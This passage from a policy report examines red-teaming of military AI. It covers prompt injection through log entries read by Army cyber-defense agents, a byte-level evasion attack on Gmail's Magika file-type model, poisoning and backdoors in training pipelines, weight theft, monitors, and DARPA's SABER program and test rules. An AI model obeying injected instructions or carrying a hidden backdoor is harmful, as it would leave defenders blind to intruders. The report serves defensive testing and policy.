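Microsoft's testers describe similar problems in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), and say that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. The testers bypassed one image-reading model's safeguards by writing instructions on a picture. In another product, the vulnerability was an outdated video-processing component, which an ordinary network tester might have found. They advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information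 it has been given.

A red team can use that advice to choose targets by listing, for each language model, who can write the text it reads, what secrets it can access and what actions it can take. Testers should spend little time on a model that reads only its owner's manuals, and much more on one that reads email from strangers, can open the staff's files and can send messages.

The US Army may soon run many models of the more dangerous kind. Project Griffin, a pilot program, is meant to produce AI agents that read feeds from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defense systems, told a conference in August 2026, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

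Prompt injection is an obvious risk here, though Sok didn't name it in the reported remarks. Even when a stranger fails to log in to a server, the server records the username they chose, and an agent may read it in the log. The stranger could use the username to tell the agent to ignore a certain address or disconnect a healthy computer. If a filter stops 99.9% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but failed logins take little effort and the attacker can keep trying.

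The Army has asked industry for an audit trail of every action, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands. These safeguards help most when an agent does something it shouldn't. For example, an administrator can reconnect a computer that the agent cut off by mistake. But if an injected instruction makes the agent ignore an intruder, there is no command to undo, and nobody can retrieve the files the intruder copied. A test of Griffin should therefore count the alarms that the agents failed to raise as well as their wrong actions.

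### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

Most of the attacks above needed only guesswork. The best recent evidence that computed attacks can also work on a deployed model is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study from October 2025. Its researchers, most of them at Google, attacked Gmail with the company's permission.

Gmail can't run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. It first checks for known malware, then uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type, and sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file won't reach the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so the researchers had an exact copy to attack.

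Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to find which of these bytes mattered most, and restricted the changes to harmless places, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of changes, the attack always worked.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success against the file-type model |
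|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| An exact copy, keeping the file working | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute, trained separately on similar data | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes, against the defended model | 50 | 20% |

These figures measure how often Magika was wrong, and fooling Magika is easier than getting malware to a victim. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack on one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus programs already missed it. They had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, since Gmail seemed to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file arrived in a second account and opened normally on Ubuntu, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the ending first.

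The study shows that a real attacker could have done this, but not that one did. It also weakens the argument that nobody would bother. Fooling Magika was a way around a scanner that is much harder to fool, so the computed attack may have been the easier route in this case.

Training a new private version of the model helped little, because attackers could train several substitutes and look for changes that fooled all of them. The researchers finally scrambled the bytes with a secret key before the model read them, using one round of AES, a standard cipher. Gmail now uses this defense, which is in the last row of the table. It depends on keeping the key and the model secret, because an intruder who stole both could compute attacks much as before.

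A military system can have the same weak point. Suppose a drone has too little bandwidth to send back all its video, so a small model on board picks out the frames worth sending. A better detector and a human analyst then examine those frames. An enemy who fools the small model doesn't need to fool either of them. A red team should look for small models that filter the input to better ones, even when nobody thinks of them as part of the targeting system.

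### What AI agents could automate

The best-documented attacks by AI agents are intrusions. In one 2026 incident, which Sok called a "reality check", an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. Earlier that year, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon work through a scenario in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once.

There is much less public evidence about agents that compute perturbations or write prompt injections against military systems. The Gmail study gives some idea of the labor they could save. The researchers adapted a published attack method, wrote a procedure for each file format to find bytes that were safe to change, and trained hundreds of substitute models. Agents are well suited to this work because it is mostly programming and the attacker can check each attempt automatically by running it through the copied model. If engineering is the main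 expense, as Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued in 2022, agents may make computed attacks considerably cheaper.

AI agents would help less against a camera in the field. An agent can design a paint pattern and test it in a simulator, but soldiers still have to spend time painting the truck, and they can't see how the enemy's detector scores it. Prompt injection avoids that delay because an agent could write 1,000 versions of a hidden instruction, try them on a public model similar to the target and send only the best ones.

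### Why retraining is not a patch

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing the faulty lines and leaving the rest alone, but a model's flaws can't be isolated this way. The same weights that make it miss a striped truck also let it recognize thousands of plain ones, and retraining changes all the weights a little. Waltzman and Szayna argued that operators may know what they wanted a system to learn but can't be sure what it has learned. They therefore thought the weakness could be reduced but not completely removed.

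The Gmail researchers measured how much adversarial training, the most successful standard defense, would have reduced accuracy. They trained versions of Magika on files they had altered to fool it. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes cut accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, tripling the number of mistakes. Training against 15 bytes pushed accuracy below 90%. When an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, the attack worked nearly every time.

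Prompt injection is hard to fix for a different reason. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Training can make it less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but can't guarantee that it won't.

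### Limiting the harm with layers

A defender only needs to make the model hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, which is the goal the Gmail study sets. Even Gmail's crude rule about file names helped, because attackers who got around it were left with an attachment that some victims couldn't easily open.

Layers help a lot if each observes the original scene, but much less if they depend on each other. In an invented example, a camera detects 70% of trucks and a thermal sensor detects 60%, with independent errors. Paint cuts the camera's rate to 20% but doesn't affect the thermal sensor.

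| How the system uses the sensors | Plain trucks found | Painted trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can report a truck | 88% | 68% |
| The thermal sensor only checks what the camera reports | 42% | 12% |

The same two sensors lose less than a quarter of their detections in the first arrangement and more than two-thirds in the second. Designers may still prefer the second because the first produces more false alarms. An enemy who sends decoys will try to cause more of those false alarms than the defenders can tolerate. If the enemy hides the truck's heat as well as painting it, both arrangements lose more detections.

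For language models, layered defense mostly means limiting what a fooled model can do. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in systems that act on their own. A designer could bar the agent that reads outside text from sending messages or changing the network, and require a person to approve whatever it recommends. The approval does little good if the person sees only the agent's summary, since the injected text may have shaped the summary too. Waltzman and Szayna also warn that operators grow complacent, and want operators to have a clear, continuous view of the system and regular work to do with it.

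Every approval takes time, and the Army wants agents because people can't respond quickly enough. It could let agents take easily reversed actions alone, such as disconnecting an office computer for ten minutes, and require approval before they shut down a radio network in use. Requiring approval doesn't help if an agent ignores an intruder, so some ordinary detection software should keep sending alarms directly to people.

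A red team can test these layers without finding a working attack on the model. It can replace the model's output with a wrong answer, for example by deleting the box around a truck or changing an agent's report to say that all is well. The team then sees whether another sensor or a person catches the error, and how long that takes.

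## Planning attacks that use intrusion to change what a model does

In a combined attack, the enemy breaks into the AI pipeline by ordinary means and then uses that access to make the model err. A red team that deletes the bounding box around a truck is imitating what a real intruder could do. Testing such an attack requires both steps, but a cyber red team may stop too early, once it has access, and an AI red team may never have to break in.

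### From the break-in to the error

Suppose Russian hackers use a developer's stolen key to enter the platform that trains a drone's tank detector, and copy the model's weights (its parameters). Russian engineers could then use the copy to design and test a paint pattern that hides tanks from the detector, and send the pattern to units at the front. They wouldn't need to access the network again, so the painted tanks might appear months after the break-in. Investigators who found the intrusion might record it as data theft and never connect it with the missed tanks.

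Hackers who stayed could alter the training data instead. They could plant a backdoor, and troops at the front could then paint its trigger on their tanks. Developers usually catch a bad model by testing it on pictures they kept out of training. But an adversary who manipulates the test data can leave important situations untested, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force. If the hackers change the label "tank" to "truck" on the same kinds of pictures in both sets, the detector will learn the wrong label and the test will count it as correct.

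An intruder can also edit the model directly. Smith and Ingram cite research in which simple changes to the weights made a face-recognition model err only on specific people. They also cite attacks that are triggered by compressing the model. Such an attack could let the detector pass its tests at full precision and misbehave only after engineers had compressed it to fit on the drone, so testers need to examine the compressed version.

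An intruder on the link between the camera and the detector can set pixel values directly, which removes the main practical obstacle to a gradient attack. But this intruder hardly needs gradients, because pasting empty road over the tank would fool the operator as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team that put patches on a jeep, make a similar point about transmitters that add false information to radar images. An enemy who can fool both people and AI has no operational reason to use noise that fools only the AI. One possible exception is an enemy who wants the stored video to look genuine afterwards, so that the miss seems to be the model's mistake.

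How long the effect lasts depends on what the intruder changes.

| What the intruder changes | How long the effect lasts | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The video feed | As long as the intruder controls the link | Compare received frames with those stored on the drone |
| The deployed weights | Until the next model update | Compare the model file with the released version |
| The compression software | Through every update, until someone repairs it | Test the finished model on the drone's own computer |
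| The training data | Through every retraining, until someone removes the bad data | Test on pictures stored where the intruder can't reach them |

Editing the deployed weights gives an intruder more control over the result than poisoning data, which the developers may filter out or never use. But poisoned data can last for years, while an army that updates its detector every week would erase a change to the weights within days.

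### What stolen knowledge adds

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show how much an attacker gains by breaking in. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as cars, ships and dogs. The classifier labeled 73% of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker five levels of knowledge. An attacker without the weights had to use a substitute model.

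| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack | Fall from 73% |
|---|---|---|
| No inside knowledge | 18% | 55 points |
| The training data | 16% | 57 points |
| The architecture (how the model's layers are arranged) | 15% | 58 points |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% | 63 points |
| The weights and the architecture | 8% | 65 points |

Stealing the weights therefore added 10 points to what an outsider could already do. The training data and the architecture together added 8, but either alone added only 2 or 3. Retraining the models could easily change differences of a point or two, so the table doesn't show whether the data or the architecture deserves more protection.

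To see what 10 points might be worth, suppose an enemy has to move 100 vehicles past the detector and loses every vehicle the detector identifies. The enemy loses 18 with no inside knowledge and 8 with stolen weights. Saving ten vehicles might justify months of work by a hacking team. An enemy with five vehicles to move would save only half a vehicle on average, and its hackers might be more useful elsewhere.

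Stealing the training data also saves the attacker from having to collect and label pictures, and Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to take more resources with each piece of information the attacker lacks. An exact copy of the model has another advantage that the averages don't reflect. The attacker can test a pattern on it before risking anyone's life, while an attacker with only a substitute model has to use the pattern in the field to find out whether it works.

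A defender who discovers the theft can't cancel stolen weights the way an administrator cancels a key. If the developers retrain the detector from scratch on the same data, the thief still has the old model, which shares the new one's architecture and training data. The attacker who caused the 63-point fall was in roughly the same position, and by that measure retraining would recover about two points.

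Zhang and colleagues also tested keeping spare models. They split the training data into three parts and trained a model on each, so that one could be deployed and then replaced if it was stolen. Each model learned from only a third of the data, and an outsider's attack cut its accuracy to between 10 and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. This made the models almost as vulnerable to outsiders as the single model was to someone who had stolen its weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend the defense only when theft of the weights is very likely.

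### Why the gap may be different in a military system

The experiment may understate what a thief gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the outsider's substitute came out very similar to the target. Even when they heavily blurred the outsider's training pictures, the attack lost only two points. A detector trained on an army's own drone footage would probably be harder for an outsider to imitate.

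The experiment also left little room for stolen weights to make a difference. Random guessing among ten labels gives 10% accuracy, so an outsider who has cut the classifier's accuracy to 18% has already done most of the possible damage. The attack used, the fast gradient sign method, is also fairly weak, and a stronger attack can make more use of the exact weights.

Other results suggest a much larger gap. Knowing the exact model improved attacks by more than 50 points, both in the Gmail study and in a test where researchers computed a clothing pattern against YOLOv8 and then tried it on YOLOv9.

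Stolen weights can also be useless in the field. Even an attacker who knows the detector perfectly can't make a distant camera resolve a small pattern, such as the patches on RAND's jeep.

So the 10-point figure is a poor guide to any particular military system. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the DoD run similar studies on the models it uses. A red team that has the developers' cooperation could do this fairly easily by computing one attack with the real weights and another with a substitute model trained on public pictures, then trying both on the detector. If the two attacks work about equally well, securing the weights won't protect the detector much, and the effort should go elsewhere.

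### Whether an intruder would bother with the model

Zhang and colleagues left attacks through the network out of their tests, partly because an enemy inside the network could also do more destructive things. The enemy could do them, but wouldn't necessarily choose to. The same passage in their report says the intruder could subtly manipulate data "while maintaining persistence", which an intelligence service may value more than destruction.

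Suppose ten tanks pass the cameras each day and the detector normally finds seven. Wiping its servers stops it for three days, so the defenders lose 21 detections, or fewer if people watch the video instead. A poisoned detector that finds half as many tanks as before loses 3.5 detections a day, so the loss passes 21 after six days and reaches about 210 if nobody notices for two months. A drop that large may be noticed sooner, and a smaller one does less harm each day, but in either case the poisoning has plenty of time to cause as large a loss as the wipe.

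Stealth also helps the intruder keep access. Wiping a server starts an investigation that will probably find the stolen key. If the model instead misses a few more tanks than usual, its operators may only discuss the training data, and the intruder can keep reading the network's traffic in the meantime.

Deniability is a weaker reason in wartime, since an army under attack rarely needs to hide that it is fighting back. It matters more before a war, when wiping a server could provoke retaliation. All detectors make mistakes, so a government that found its model performing badly might struggle to convince itself, let alone its allies, that a foreign state was responsible.

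An attacker also has good reasons to choose destruction. The attacker may not be able to tell whether a poisoned model is failing as intended, and the next update could undo months of work even if no one has noticed the attack. A wipe takes effect at a chosen hour, which is what a commander wants at the start of an offensive. The same access allows both a quiet change for months and a wipe on the day of the offensive. A red team that gets into a training platform should therefore report both what it could have destroyed and what it could have changed unnoticed.

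Smith and Ingram write that attackers are already shifting from goals such as gaining privileges to manipulating what AI systems produce. The new goals they list are slowing a system down, flooding it with false positives and making it less accurate. The real incidents they cite don't show this shift. The attacker behind the fake PyTorch package stole usernames and files, a conventional goal, and the examples of altered models come from research. The claim is better read as a forecast. The list is still useful to testers, who might otherwise look only for missed targets. An intruder can also defeat a detector by making it take ten seconds over each frame, even if its answers stay correct.

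### Cyber defense as the first line

The National Academies consider intrusion the most likely way for an adversary to corrupt military AI. They call strong cyber defense the first line against "many (probably most) adversarial attacks", and find that attacks requiring free access to the model are unlikely to be practical given the protections on deployed Air Force systems. The expert committee based this view on judgment rather than a count of attacks. It clearly holds for combined attacks, which can't begin without an intrusion.

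An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. The National Academies acknowledge that an attack computed on a more accessible model may carry over to the real one, as it did for RAND's outsider, who cut accuracy to 18%. They also recommend zero trust, and write that it could cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too optimistic, because verifying a camera proves which camera sent the picture, but a truck in the picture may still have stripes that fool the model. The same chapter warns that camouflage and deception can succeed despite strong cyber defenses.

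Cyber defense matters most against backdoors, because testing can't rule them out. Even if a tester knew that the trigger was a five-by-five grid of black or white squares, there would be more than 33 million patterns to try, before allowing for size, position and color. The National Academies therefore advise making such attacks hard to carry out and adding a monitor that checks the model's performance while it runs. Testers can make the model fail as if someone had triggered a backdoor and see whether the monitor reacts. The monitor should catch a detector that stops finding anything at all, but it would have much more trouble catching one that misses a single tank marked with the trigger.

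CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that flaws in models could give states a new reason to hack each other. To fool a well-hidden model reliably, an attacker has to know a particular flaw in it. The attacker may therefore break in while developers are still building the system, to find a flaw or create one. The defender has a similar motive to break into the attacker's networks and learn which attack to prepare for, and each side may take the other's spying as preparation for war.

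CSET is writing about machine learning that defends networks, and it calls the forecast speculative. Its reasoning would apply to a target detector only if inside knowledge makes a large difference. The flaws in a model are a weak reason to break in if an outsider does nearly as well as an attacker with stolen knowledge of the model, as in RAND's experiment, but a strong reason if the gap is closer to 50 points. If the gap is that large, red teams should look for intruders in the laboratories and contractors' offices that develop new detectors, years before anyone deploys them.

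### How SABER tests combined attacks

DARPA's SABER program is the main public attempt to test such attacks on real military equipment. Its manager, Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" even though the whole pipeline was open to attack. SABER concentrates on models that interpret sensor data, because DARPA expects near-term military systems to use them widely, and leaves out language models.

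Under the March 2025 solicitation for Bastian's program, the red team will not be given any access in advance, whether a database login, a backdoor on a sensor or the model's weights. The team must gain access as part of the attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It may do so by hacking or by placing a patch where the camera will see it.

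The team may use any method to get in, but the damage must come through the AI. The team may hack into a vehicle to steal the model's weights and improve a later attack, alter the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly, or tamper with the software that runs the model. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly, and DARPA isn't interested in cyberattacks on the command network.

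These limits keep the program from turning into an ordinary hacking exercise. Because they also bar the team from choosing destructive alternatives, SABER can't settle RAND's argument about them. The exercises can show how well combined attacks work, but not whether an enemy would rather wipe a server.

In one of DARPA's examples, the red team enters a data store and poisons the pictures used for retraining, so that the model does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. For example, an army that tested its vehicles only in the Nevada desert might approve a model that fails in a Baltic forest. DARPA doesn't guarantee that the vehicle's developers will retrain on the poisoned data, which is realistic because a real intruder wouldn't have that guarantee either.

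DARPA will also compare different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which seems to mean that the attacker can't even query the model. Giving testers access at the start solves a practical problem, though it may seem to relax the rule about earning access. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of reaching the model from there and a 60% chance of then making it fail as planned. All three steps succeed only 9% of the time, so five full attempts have a 62% chance of producing no success, which would teach the testers very little about the model. If they start some runs with access, they can measure the last step directly, but they shouldn't report 60% as the chance that a real attack would succeed.

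Comparing those levels of access could also replace RAND's 10 points with a figure for a real military vehicle, measured outdoors.

### Two exercises and eight experiments

The program has two nine-month exercises. The first uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, heat sensors, satellite positioning, laser ranging and radar, so fooling one sensor may not be enough. The second exercise uses a small helicopter-style drone, and the red team tries to make it fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably have only an ordinary camera and a heat sensor.

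Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. In the rest, it uses whatever the contractors have developed since. A person supervises the systems, and DARPA intends to consider that person's decisions as well as the machine's performance. It also plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are.

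### Scoring an attack

Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness, R, as follows:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle normally averages 20 miles an hour but only 12 under attack, P is 0.6. T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the money it costs, both scaled from 0 to 1. The three values of θ (theta) are weights that add up to one and express how much P, T and C each matter. A lower P, T or C gives a higher R, so attacks that are damaging, quick and cheap score highest.

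The inputs in this table are invented, and the three weights are equal. The cheap attack might be a set of printed patches, and the costly one might be a break-in to poison the training data.

| | P | T | C | Weighted sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Costly attack | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The cheap attack scores higher even though it does less damage. The last row shows a problem with the formula. With equal weights, doing nothing beats both attacks because it takes no time or money. If T and C share the remaining weight equally, the cheap attack beats doing nothing only when performance gets more than 47% of the weight, and the costly attack beats the cheap one only above 71%. DARPA plans to set the weights separately for each exercise, and that choice could decide whether break-ins look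 worthwhile. Scoring only attacks that do some minimum amount of damage would be a simple safeguard.

DARPA's targets are for R to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. The team could reach these without doing any more harm to the vehicle. If the costly attack's T fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and its C from 0.8 to 0.5, R would rise by 40%, from 1.43 to 2.0, even if the vehicle went no slower than before. A cheaper attack is a greater threat, so this would be useful to know, but a reader who saw only R might think the vehicle had become easier to stop. Test reports should therefore give P, T and C separately.

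The formula also has no term for stealth or for how long an attack lasts. An attack noticed within an hour scores the same as one that goes unnoticed for two months, if their other figures match. This underrates combined attacks in particular, because they take longer to prepare and their main advantage is that they can last.

### Awards and results so far

At least three companies have SABER contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract database BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated February 1, 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, and it is leading the work on physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

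DARPA had planned to start the program in November 2025. Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to the contract database HigherGov. If the program began with that contract and has kept to its schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027. Three of its four experiments would have taken place by the end of November 2026.

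No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and detailed ones may never be. Participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance, and DARPA has to approve anything the contractors want to publish. A DoD planner may be able to get the results from DOT&E, which DARPA names among the organizations due to take over SABER's methods.

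## Deciding who tests what

A combined attack needs people who can break into a network and people who can make a model err. DARPA set up SABER's red team to include both. An ordinary weapon program gets its testers under the DoD's test rules, which cover cyberattacks and attacks on AI in separate manuals, so the program has to work out for itself how the two fit together.

### Six phases of cyber testing

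The DoD's 2020 guidebook on cyber testing divided the work into six phases, and Bastian used them to show what AI testing lacked. For the drone that looks for tanks, they would run roughly like this:

1. **Understand the requirements.** Testers establish what the system has to keep doing under attack, such as getting video to the operator.
2. **Characterize the attack surface.** They list the ways in, from the radio link to the software libraries.
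3. **Cooperative vulnerability identification.** They look for flaws with the developers' help, while the design can still change.
4. **Adversarial developmental testing.** They attack the unfinished system as an enemy would.
5. **Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment.** Operational testers examine the system in realistic conditions, with its owners' help.
6. **Adversarial assessment.** A red team attacks while a military unit tries to carry out a mission with the system.

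The cooperative phases save the red team time, because a developer can point out in five minutes an open port that the team might need two days to find.

The DoD has since rewritten the developmental part, while operational testing continues separately. A third version of the guidebook came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a DoD information center for cybersecurity. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February 25, 2026, replaces numbered phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting.

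Under the manual, testers reassess the risks after changes such as a software release or a new attack technique, but the manual's list of changes doesn't include retraining a model. No red team can return after every retraining, so a program needs its own rule for when a new model is different enough to attack again.

### Who may act as a cyber red team

*DoDI 8585.01*, a Department of Defense instruction from January 2024, governs the department's cyber red teams. It sets the limits of their authority, the process for checking their skills and who is responsible for any risks they create. According to ExecutiveGov, it defines such a team as a multidisciplinary group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. That definition doesn't exclude machine-learning specialists, so a certified team could recruit one without waiting for a new rule.

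Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) describes the instruction as an attempt to fill gaps in earlier guidance. HSToday reported that in 2020 the DoD's inspector general found the handling of red-team findings haphazard, and that the Joint Staff agreed to make units report what they had done about them. Flaws in a model will be hard to track in any such system, because retraining may only reduce a flaw, leaving it unclear whether the finding is closed.

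The 2026 manual treats a closed test range like a development laboratory, so a program can run cyber tests there without a certified red team or the usual security authorizations. Uncertified machine-learning specialists could therefore attack a copy of the drone's pipeline on such a range, but they would normally have to work under a certified team to try the same attack on a live network.

### What the rules require for AI

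The strongest requirement is in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. For AI-enabled systems, the manual requires this testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", so a program that tests only its network doesn't comply.

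The manual also requires program managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers keep a set of test data that the developers never see, which would make it harder for an intruder in the developers' network to corrupt both the training and the test. Evaluators also have to consider the effects of compressing a model.

But the manual gives little detail on how to carry out the attacks, and its glossary defines one of them, extraction, as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques. That describes ordinary data processing, whereas NIST uses the word for stealing or copying a model. Planners should put NIST's definition in the test plan, because otherwise a contractor could meet the written requirement without trying to copy the model.

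As issued in December 2024, the manual also excludes generative AI, on the grounds that test procedures for it were not mature. So it wouldn't cover the agents the Army wants for its networks or a language model that reads intercepted messages.

The 2026 cyber manual has no such exclusion, but covers AI more briefly. Its table of things an enemy might attack lists poisoned training data and model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction for planners to consider. A second table describes 26 types of test, none specific to AI. The closest is probably "system misuse and abuse testing", which covers unexpected ways of using a system. A planner could therefore work through the whole second table without assigning anyone to test the model.

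Two other provisions in the cyber manual make that omission harder to defend. Test plans have to cover both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one, so a team still has to consider evasion even if evidence shows that intrusion is more common. Plans also can't leave out a component because everyone knows it will fail, so an engineer can't skip testing a detector against adversarial patches on the grounds that they fool every detector.

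Congress has also required the DoD to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, covering threats such as model tampering, model extraction and prompt injection. Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the department 180 days to do this, so the deadline fell in June 2026.

The difference between laws and manuals has become important because the DoD is trying to field AI faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The January strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. The board can't waive section 1512 or the laws that require operational and live-fire testing, but it could probably waive some of the detail in the manuals,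 which contain most of the instructions about attacking models.

### DARPA's four gaps

In March 2025, Bastian compared AI testing with the six phases of cyber testing. AI had rough versions of the first three, in which people thought about requirements and attack surfaces in the abstract and looked for flaws in isolation. It had no equivalent of the last three, which include both adversarial phases. Bastian then listed what was missing under four headings.

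| Area | What DARPA found missing in March 2025 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Adequate tools for attacking AI in the field | SABER is paying contractors to develop and combine them |
| Processes | Tested procedures for a complete attack on an AI-enabled system | The 2026 cyber manual names some attacks on AI, and SABER is meant to produce procedures |
| Places | A test ground for attacks that mix hacking, physical objects and altered data | The 2026 manual makes closed ranges easier to use, and SABER is due to test in battlefield settings |
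| People | Guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams | The DoD is adding AI to the required training for cyber staff |

None of these changes fills its gap completely. A program office that needs a test next spring can't wait for SABER to finish in early 2028. Testers also had official documents before they had a tested way to attack the model. The manual requiring poisoning and evasion tests was already three months old when Bastian spoke, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) had appeared a month earlier.

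The personnel gap may be the hardest to fill. Commanders rely on certification to know that a cyber red team can attack a live system without wrecking it. AI red teams have no equivalent credential, so a commander must either trust the members individually or refuse the test, and refusing is safer for the commander's career.

### How much testing capacity there is

The DoD is about 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of some 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). That figure covers all cyber jobs, so the shortage among red teams could be larger or smaller. The 2026 manual describes cyber test teams as "low-supply but high-demand" and tells programs to plan for them early, which hints that red teams are scarce too.

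Mark Gorak, the official who gave the figure, said that AI would become a fundamental part of training for all of these jobs. He also wants to test job candidates on a cyber range, where they would need AI tools to finish in time, which suggests that the training is at least partly about using AI. Someone who hacks faster with an AI assistant may still not know how to hide a truck from a detector. A planner who hears that the whole cyber workforce has had AI training should ask whether anyone practiced attacking a model. Gorak's hiring test would be a good place to add such a task.

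In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier staff. The office decides which of the programs it oversees may depart from the AI test manual, and it now has fewer people to judge whether a program has a good reason to skip an evasion test.

The DoD also has more to test, because on May 1, 2026, it went from one frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say that it didn't expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance (confidence that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but didn't assign the work to an office or direct any money to it. Kane and Chaudhry are arguing for more investment, but the mismatch is clear from the number of vendors alone.

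### Two literatures with almost no overlap

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 69 papers about cyber red teams with 99 about AI red teams, using the usual stages of a red-team engagement. Every AI paper reported a team exploiting an AI component, but no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, exploiting an ordinary software flaw, or pre-engagement work such as agreeing on targets and rules.

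Part of this result comes from how people label papers. A paper about exploiting a model gets called AI red-teaming, so we would expect all 99 to exploit one. Many systems in the cyber papers may have had no AI component to exploit. Published papers also leave out most military and commercial work. At least one working AI red team, Microsoft's, also examines ordinary software.

The stages missing on the AI side are harder to justify, because every AI-enabled system has ordinary software around the model and any team can agree on a realistic enemy before it starts. Sinha and colleagues describe how such omissions affected research on jailbreaks, which get a language model to produce forbidden content. Critics complained that some of the researchers never checked whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. A military team would make a similar mistake if it spent a month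 computing a pattern to hide a truck without testing whether a tarpaulin would hide it.

### The case for merging the teams

Sinha and colleagues want the DoD and others to treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Cyber teams would add people who understand models, or AI teams would add people who understand networks. They mainly argue that a team confined to one part of the system isn't imitating an enemy, who would attack the weakest part. Testing the parts separately can also understate or overstate the risk, because components that are secure alone can be vulnerable in combination, and good controls can keep a system safe even if its model is insecure.

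They also think AI teams would gain working habits that cyber teams have developed over decades. Cyber teams agree on written rules of engagement, keep profiles of particular enemies and use well-maintained tools such as Metasploit, a standard collection of attack software. AI teams mostly use research code that nobody maintains. Cybersecurity has expanded to cover new technology before, including cloud services and connected household devices.

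Disclosure is another weak point. Researchers found a flaw that let them extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. The same could happen in the military if two contractors' detectors shared a weakness and only one contractor saw the red team's report.

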